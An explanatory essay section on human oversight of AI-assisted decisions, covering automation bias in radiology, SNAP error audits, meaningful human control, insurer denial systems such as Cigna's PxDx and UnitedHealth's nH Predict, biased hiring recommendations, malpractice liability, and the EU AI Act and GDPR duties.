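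Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists, and call this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists are meant to adjust their threshold to how likely cancer is, but a low score could also make them search less carefully. Lång and colleagues argue that harmful automation bias did not seem to occur, because false alarms did not increase. That is weak evidence, since a radiologist reassured by a low score would miss cancers without raising false alarms. The later figures on interval cancers are more convincing. If low scores had often led radiologists to miss tumours, interval cancers should have become more common, unless the software's help with other cases made up for it.

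Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and all worked at one centre with one AI system. Lång and colleagues warn that overreliance could grow as people come to trust the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and a way to reduce workload, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Stockholm and Copenhagen have already replaced two readers with one radiologist who has access to AI, according to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*.

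### Errors outside the AI's flags

The Swedish programme had enough radiologists to read every mammogram at least once, but US states can't thoroughly check every payment in SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. Under a 2025 law, states whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of benefits will have to cover part of the programme's cost from October 2027. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check some cases before the money goes out.

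*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways to choose what staff check, using records of real cases and their errors. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and staff search the riskiest cases for errors. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub, and staff check only the flags. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

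Of the 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below that level, risk ranking alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In states where both risk ranking and the combined method succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

In Massachusetts, staff who checked only what the simulated AI flagged ran out of errors to correct while the state's error rate was still above 6%. The AI couldn't detect errors that left no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Ordinary review could find them, so adding it brought more states below the threshold.

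But in the combined method, staff did not search flagged cases for other errors, so if the AI flagged a mistyped rent, nobody looked for an undeclared job. This is one reason Washington, D.C. narrowly missed the target. When Chohlas-Wood let staff also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 reached the target, but usually at a higher cost.

These results depend on assumed success rates. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a ten-minute search of one part of a case, such as earned income, had a 50% chance of correcting every error there, and that a five-minute check of a correct flag had an 80% chance of success. The first figure seems optimistic for undeclared jobs, since the auditors who found these errors had interviewed the households again and collected new information. The assumption about what the AI can detect matters even more. AI flags alone were enough in only 14 states if the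 AI could detect a narrower range of errors, and in all 27 if it could detect a broader range. A state would have to test such a system on its own files to learn which range is more realistic.

### Random checks of cases nobody would see

Chohlas-Wood could run this simulation only because states already audit a random sample of SNAP households every month. If states had audited only cases that looked suspicious, the records would contain few errors from files that look normal, and nobody could estimate how common those errors are.

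An organisation that lets AI settle cases alone needs the same kind of sample. Under the deferral rule, checking a claim with a stated 2% chance of error wastes money, but the rule assumes that the 2% is accurate. The insurer can test that assumption only by having people check some of those claims.

Suppose the true error rate for the 900 routine claims has risen to 8%. Each claim then costs $40 on average with the AI and $30 with a person, so the insurer loses $9,000 a day by leaving them all to the AI. Checking nine of them at random costs $90 a day. Over 20 working days, those checks would include about 14 wrong decisions instead of the expected four.

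Complaints can't replace these checks. A supplier will probably call about an underpayment but may not report an overpayment. A patient whose claim the model wrongly denies may assume that the insurer is right. Medicine has an advantage because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, but by then the patient has lost the benefit of early treatment.

The insurer has to choose cases for review at random. If it checks only the claims with the highest risk scores, it will keep missing the errors that the model makes with high confidence. A random sample also shows how people perform on cases the AI normally keeps. A learned deferral system needs that information, and deferred cases alone don't provide it.

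Errors in such a sample will be rare, so checkers should decide each claim without seeing the AI's answer, and someone else should settle any disagreements. If the AI is wrong on 2% of these claims and the checkers on 4%, most disagreements will come from the checkers' mistakes. An insurer that counted them all against the AI would assign human reviewers claims that the AI handles better.

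## What makes a decision the reviewer's own

Random checks can show how often an AI is wrong, but not whether the people who approve its outputs are making their own decisions. Suppose two radiologists each receive a head scan on which software has correctly diagnosed a bleed. The first studies the scan, considers whether the bright patch could be a harmless calcification, and signs the report. The second signs without opening the scan. Both patients get the right treatment, and the hospital's records of the two cases look the same.

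Both radiologists had formal authority, because the hospital's rules allowed them to accept or reject the diagnosis. Both also had some causal influence, since treatment could not begin without a signature. But only the first radiologist's signature depended on what was in the scan. If the patch had been a calcification, the first radiologist would probably have rejected the diagnosis, while the second would have signed anyway. The first radiologist can also give their own reasons for the decision, based on the shape and position of the patch, while the second can say only that the software found a bleed.

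A person can also have authority, influence or reasons without having all three. A junior doctor may have careful reasons for an objection but no influence on the decision because nobody reads it. An insurance reviewer who overturns a denial out of irritation with the model changes the outcome without a good reason. Agency here means a person's ability to assess a case for themselves and act on that assessment. The second radiologist had that ability but deferred to the software.

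The first radiologist saw the software's diagnosis before the scan, so the idea of a bleed came from the software. The decision can still be the radiologist's own, since doctors also get ideas from colleagues. It matters more whether the radiologist would have dropped the idea if the scan had contradicted it. Reviewers may not know whether they would. The mammogram readers in Taib's experiment could presumably have given reasons for their decisions, but with the software they missed many cancers they had found without it.

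### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Someone with the first three is morally responsible for the result, whatever their intentions. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions software could knowingly overturn its high rankings of applicants of colour. That would be bad review, but the decision would still be entirely the reviewer's own.

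A reviewer has to understand enough to disagree, but it is not obvious how much that is. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) set a high standard in *Automation complacency*, arguing that if no clinician could assess everything behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, accepting it amounts to letting the software decide. Opponents of such standards reply, according to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, that doctors routinely rely on MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't explain.

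Diagnostic software is not fully comparable to a scanner, because it supplies an interpretation, while a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret. But a radiologist who can recognise a calcification can reject a wrong diagnosis without knowing how the software reached it. Review is harder when a model predicts, from thousands of past records, that a patient who looks well will deteriorate overnight. The doctor may find nothing at the bedside that supports or contradicts the prediction. The doctor can still decide whether to rely on the model based on its record with similar patients, but cannot independently judge what will happen to this one.

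Reviewers also need evidence beyond the AI's output. An insurance reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a file may notice that the summary contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out a specialist's letter. Giving the reviewer the full 300-page file would hardly help if they had only two minutes to read it.

However, a short time can be enough. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. An experienced radiologist may likewise recognise a large bleed in seconds. Reviewers have enough time if they could still find contrary evidence and act on it, and how long that takes depends on the case.

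The power to override also has to be real. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that an organisation ignores by default. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel when they have fewer options by having 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. For each one, the screen listed six actions, and people had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some people could choose from all six actions, while for others an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. The AI left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

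People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They had also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the only action the AI left them was the right one. People with two options did not feel significantly less responsible than people with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. An insurance reviewer whose screen offers one recommendation and a "reject" button may feel they have just as little choice.

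Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, though. In the last emergency in the study by Faas and colleagues, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had chosen between several useless actions felt more responsible for it than people who had only one. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and this result suggests that such choices could make people feel more responsible without giving them more control.

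Having to answer for a decision can make reviewers more careful, but it can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may accept outputs they doubt. A hospital could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. A decision can still be the reviewer's own if they never have to answer for it, as when an anonymous online worker studies a photograph and corrects its label.

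### Meaningful human control

A reviewer's agency is only one part of human control over a system. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control", but few explained what made control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing. They based these on Fischer and Ravizza's philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

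Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers when only the wolves were in snow, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To judge whether a system tracks the right thing, people have to ask what it would do if the facts were different, as with the two radiologists.

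Tracing means that at least one person who designed or used the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person may have acted long before the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Similarly, a hospital director who buys software without asking how it was tested may be responsible for a bleed it misses a year later.

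The same person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a hospital, the vendor's engineers might know their software misses small bleeds and assume that radiologists will find them. The radiologists might accept responsibility for every report but believe the software finds small bleeds reliably. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, even though a qualified person signs every report.

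On this account, the person who understands the system need not be the reviewer. If the hospital's medical director had tested the bleed software, knew its weaknesses and accepted responsibility for using it, the hospital might have meaningful control over it even when a radiologist signs off on its results without reading them. The radiologist would still have contributed nothing to the diagnosis. An organisation can therefore control its AI even when its reviewers have little agency.

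Control can also serve bad purposes. An insurer that knowingly set its model to deny valid claims would have it firmly under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and leave open whose reasons a system should track. That is a serious gap for insurance, where managers, reviewers and patients may want different things. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found that 17 of the works it examined mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking, but that they gave no consistent picture of which conditions are essential for meaningful human control.

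### The moral crumple zone

When control and responsibility separate, the person closest to the machine may take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of a technology they had limited control over.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the reactor core melted. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. The operators did make the accident worse, but early news reports focused on their errors and paid little attention to the conditions behind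 them.

Rules can assign this kind of blame before anything goes wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so the failure is the pilot's. A hospital would do the same if it approved unreliable software on the condition that a doctor check every output, because every error that reached a patient would count as the doctor's.

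The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents, and suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised event. These cases are too few to show how common moral crumple zones are.

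Some clinicians already expect to be in this position. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for each decision. Physicians agreed, but pointed out that they don't control how the software is designed or works. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following harmful AI advice, and compared making such decisions to "standing on sand".

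However, a reviewer can't use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse every mistake. If the second radiologist had plenty of time, a clear scan and real authority, then signing without reading the scan was negligent. If the hospital allowed 20 seconds per scan, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set that limit.

### The argument for deference

So far, this section has assumed that reviewers should judge for themselves. But if the AI is more accurate than they are, there is a serious argument that they should not:

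1. A reviewer should rely on the most accurate source available.
2. On this kind of case, the AI is more accurate than the reviewer.
3. The reviewer can't recognise the AI's errors well enough to improve on its results.
4. The reviewer should therefore follow the AI whenever they disagree.
5. A judgement that never changes the decision only takes up time, so the reviewer has no reason to form one.

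The first premise is hard to reject in medicine. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* argues that it would be unethical for clinicians to prefer information they know to be less accurate. The rest of the argument resembles philosophers' pre-emption thesis, in which an authority's view replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that most people already treat calculators this way.

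In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects pre-emption for AI but explains its appeal. If an authority reliably outperforms someone, any compromise between their views risks making that person less accurate than deferring would. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims wrong, a reviewer working alone gets 200 wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 230 claims, and the AI is right on 190 of those. If the reviewer always follows the AI, 50 errors remain. If the reviewer sides with the AI on a random half of the disagreements, about 125 remain.

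But reviewers don't have to choose at random. If this reviewer overrode the AI on only 20 claims and was right on 15 of them, the number of errors would fall to 40. A person who knows when to disagree can therefore reduce errors even when the AI is far more accurate overall. Whether the third premise is true depends on the particular reviewers, so an organisation has to test it. It was true of the clinicians in four of Campagner's seven data sets and false in the other three.

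The second premise can also mean less than it seems to. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether these cells make up at least 10% of the sample, but experts disagree about borderline cells. If researchers settle each disagreement by majority vote, 94% accuracy means that the software agrees with the majority 94% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about borderline cells, but not to trust the reviewer instead, because the reviewer's judgement is one more expert opinion.

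### Reasons to keep judging independently

A reviewer may have information the AI doesn't have. Janhonen and colleagues describe software that recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy based on the patient's medical records. But the patient struggles to walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and inside. A clinician who knows this should reject the recommendation, however accurate the software usually is.

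Lange uses such cases to support treating an AI's output as one reason among others. A user should defer to the AI unless the case lies outside the area in which it was validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider. In practice, this rule is closer to the argument for deference than Lange suggests, because it gives reviewers a reason to look for exceptions but not to work through every ordinary case for themselves. The clinician could also tell the software about the stairs and ask again, but would then be supplying information more than judging the case.

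A different reply is based on responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that software has no obligations to a patient, so people want a doctor who can answer for the decision. A doctor can hardly explain a diagnosis without considering the evidence for it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, adds that declining to follow a more accurate system isn't automatically negligent. English law judges doctors by what a competent person could reasonably understand and do in the circumstances, and accuracy statistics don't settle that.

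People can take responsibility for relying on something without checking each result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. A medical director could likewise be responsible for a policy of following well-tested software. Responsibility therefore requires someone who understands the system and the risks of relying on it, but that person need not judge every scan. A patient harmed because a doctor's judgement was less accurate than the software's also might not be comforted that a human made the mistake.

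Many decisions also depend on what the patient values. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) draws on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who argues that the right treatment depends partly on a patient's own situation and priorities. On this view, a doctor should help the patient weigh the reasons, not replace the patient's beliefs with the doctor's. An AI might predict accurately that surgery would add a year of life, but the patient may care more about avoiding months of recovery. Similarly, a customer may prefer waiting longer for an insurance decision to sending the insurer more of their medical history.

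This reply is much weaker for factual questions. Nobody's priorities affect whether a scan shows a bleed or what an invoice adds up to. Reviewers who never speak to the patient may also know no more about the patient's priorities than the AI does. Kerasidou and Kerasidou object more broadly that medicine looks for causes while AI finds only correlations. However, they discuss a counterexample from the philosopher Alex London, that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood even though it is unclear why it works. A patient who needs a diagnosis today may reasonably accept one based on a reliable correlation.

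Finally, someone has to notice if the AI stops being more accurate than its reviewers. If every reviewer deferred, an organisation would have no human judgements to compare with the AI's, and its staff might lose the skill to make them. But random checks could reveal a decline without anyone judging every case, and the heart-sound experiment showed that even judging every case might not be enough.

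These replies show that independent judgement is useful, but not that it is valuable in itself. For a task like reading invoice totals, a company with a well-tested model and regular random checks could reasonably let its workers accept the model's readings of the remaining invoices. The case for independent judgement is stronger when reviewers can learn things the AI can't, or when the decision depends on someone's values, though the values that matter most are then usually not the reviewer's.

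### The patient, applicant or customer

A reviewer can have every form of agency described here while the person affected has none. Suppose an insurance reviewer reads a patient's whole file, thinks hard and denies the claim, but sends a letter with no reason and no way to appeal. Another insurer's model denies a similar claim automatically, but the letter lists the missing evidence and includes the phone number of someone who can reverse the decision. The second patient has more power to change the outcome, even though the first decision is more clearly a person's own.

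Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional. The person affected also needs to be able to understand, question and reshape the decision. One response is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. An applicant might learn, for example, that a specialist's letter would be enough for approval.

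Ji objects that recourse usually begins after someone else has decided which results are available. The applicant can supply the letter but may have no way to ask why the insurer requires one, or why it doesn't cover the treatment they would prefer. A patient who seems to choose freely can face the same problem. If software ranks treatments and the doctor presents only the top three, the patient may never learn that waiting was a reasonable alternative. Ji is mainly concerned with decisions that can change the course of someone's life, and the argument matters less for a supplier who just wants a wrong invoice corrected.

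Patients can't question an AI's part in a decision if they don't know about it. Berz argues that doctors should tell patients when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment, particularly if it is known to work less well for people like them. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a good record of people and AI working together can give a patient a reason to accept their conclusion. But they warn that results can be worse for some groups even when the overall record is good, so a patient may need to ask about results for people with the same condition.

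Making an AI more accurate won't answer some of the questions people most want to ask. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes over ending treatment often arise because families don't know the main reason for the decision. Doctors may believe that the treatment can no longer help, or the hospital may be rationing it. The family couldn't learn which is true from a more accurate prediction of survival. A doctor who had weighed the evidence could tell them, but one who had signed the AI's recommendation without reading it might not know.

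People also differ in what they can do about a decision. A competent patient who distrusts a recommended operation can usually refuse it, whether or not the doctor thought carefully, but someone whose insurance claim has been denied depends on the insurer, a regulator or a court to reconsider.

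## Review in business, and what the law requires of it

A patient benefits when a reviewer reads the file before confirming a denial, but the insurer may not, because careful reviewers cost money and overturn denials that would have saved it more. Businesses seldom take away reviewers' authority to disagree with an AI, but they can get much the same result by arranging the work so that reviewers hardly ever use that authority.

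### How review becomes a formality

Suppose an insurer gives a reviewer 400 recommended denials in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds for each. If a patient's file takes five minutes to read, the reviewer can read at most 96 files, even if the other 304 denials take no time.

The insurer may also rank reviewers by how many claims they close. The screen may let them confirm a whole page of denials with one click but require a written justification for each override. If the justification takes 20 minutes, each override takes the time allotted to about 17 claims. A reviewer who overturns ten denials spends more than 40% of the day writing justifications and will look slow in the rankings. Bonuses could offset this, but the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as the AI improves.

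Together, these rules make it quicker and easier for reviewers to agree with the model than to override it, whatever is in the file, though each rule has a legitimate purpose. Managers need to know how much work their staff do, and a written reason for an override can help to improve the model.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare claims with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported from internal records that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the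 denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 75 doctors over the two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One director had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

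Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review and deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Proper review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors not reviewing the claims.

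Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that its reviews happen after treatment, so a denial withholds payment rather than care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

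In that lawsuit, a proposed class action in California, the patients' health plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors had complied because they were the ones using the system. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

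The ruling, from the end of March 2025, decided only that parts of the case could proceed. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, and all the claims of three patients whose cases had apparently not gone through PxDx. On 30 October 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

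### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth is about a prediction that may have become a target. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

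Lokken's estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*).

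Whether naviHealth's predictions worked as a guide depends largely on what happened to employees who departed from them. Internal documents reportedly show that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If managers enforced the target, a care coordinator who thought a patient needed another week would have risked discipline by saying so, even with the formal authority to do it.

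The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, patients challenged about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18. News reports often give the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nobody can infer from those 20 how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Such a high reversal rate is still a good reason to examine a random sample of them.

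In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked several of the families' claims but not their claims for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the families could argue that it had broken this promise.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, gives the families access to much of the evidence they would need. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions, on its internal AI Review Board, and on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommended how long patients should stay. It does not have to disclose the source code, which seems sensible because the code could show how the system made its predictions but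 not whether employees felt free to reject them.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the families' account, but stricter instructions to human reviewers could also have caused it. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

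### Hiring recommendations

The insurance cases involve pressure from an employer. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when reviewers face no such pressure and the AI is biased.

The researchers asked 528 people in the US to screen candidates for 16 jobs, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always chose more from one group than the other.

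Each participant did one round without AI and then three with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés, and also tested the same bias in reverse. In the severe version, the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants did, as estimated by a statistical model of 1,526 rounds.

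| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

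Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly, in both directions. They departed significantly from its recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed them most of the time. Thinking poorly of the AI gave limited protection against its bias. For high-status jobs, people who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

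Every candidate the AI recommended in this experiment was qualified, so a recruiter who checked each recommendation carefully would have had no reason to reject it. The bias shows only when someone counts recommendations across many vacancies, which is a job for whoever controls the system. Case-by-case review is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of discrimination.

Some participants took an implicit association test before the task. The test measures how quickly people link, for example, a racial group with high status. The University of Washington (2025) announced that bias fell by 13% among those who took the test first, but the evidence for this is limited. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant.

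The participants were online volunteers, and many had little experience of hiring. They also lost nothing by following the AI, since the candidates were equally good. A manager who has to work with the person hired might look harder for differences. But the University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Many employers are therefore relying on the safeguard that failed in this study.

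### Who gets the blame

Reviewers also have to consider the risk to themselves if they are wrong. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a *Nature Health* study of one such risk, malpractice liability. The study's 282 mock jurors read about a patient with signs of a stroke. Software correctly flagged the patient's head scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors then gave a drug that made the bleed worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

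In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Among participants who read the first version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) who read the second. According to the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

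The second radiologist missed the same bleed twice and harmed the patient just as badly. Jurors may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care, or the first opinion as evidence that the radiologist had not simply dismissed the software. The study can't separate these explanations, because the same radiologist both gave a first opinion and read the scan twice.

Earlier research by the same group found that people blame a radiologist less for a mistake if the AI made it too. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore encourage an unsure radiologist to rely too much on the software and agree with it even when their own reading is better. If they confirm a false alarm, for example, a stroke patient may not get a drug that would have helped. The radiologist also remains in the moral crumple zone for errors that the software did not make.

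Judgement-first review may weaken this incentive. The share of mock jurors who blamed the radiologist who read twice was close to the share in scenarios without AI. A hospital might therefore adopt this order for legal protection, even though there was no sign in the heart-sound experiment that it makes decisions more accurate. However, the mock jurors individually answered an online question about one invented case, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Nobody has tested whether reading first would protect a radiologist when the AI misses a bleed.

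### The EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. Paragraph 1 requires them to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 3, the safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

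Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to override or stop it, understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is modest, since neither Vicente and Matute's warnings nor the training of Qazi's physicians reliably protected people from the bias.

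Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera with a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. Separate verification matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer may simply repeat it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must tell people if a system from the Act's list of sensitive uses helps to make decisions about them. A hospital that gave its radiologists 20 seconds per scan would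 arguably fail to provide "necessary support", but the Act doesn't mention time, workload or performance targets.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and systems in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Steptoe notes that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26.

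Many systems will never have to meet these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can prevent people from getting a loan as high-risk uses. The radiologist's bleed detector would normally count too, because it is a medical device. For private health insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing but not claims, so a model that recommends denying claims doesn't obviously qualify. A system that public authorities use to decide who gets healthcare benefits would. Software that reads invoices isn't on the list.

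### Decisions based solely on automated processing

European data protection law already applies, including to insurers, however their software is classified under the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Paragraph 2 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, paragraph 3 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health data.
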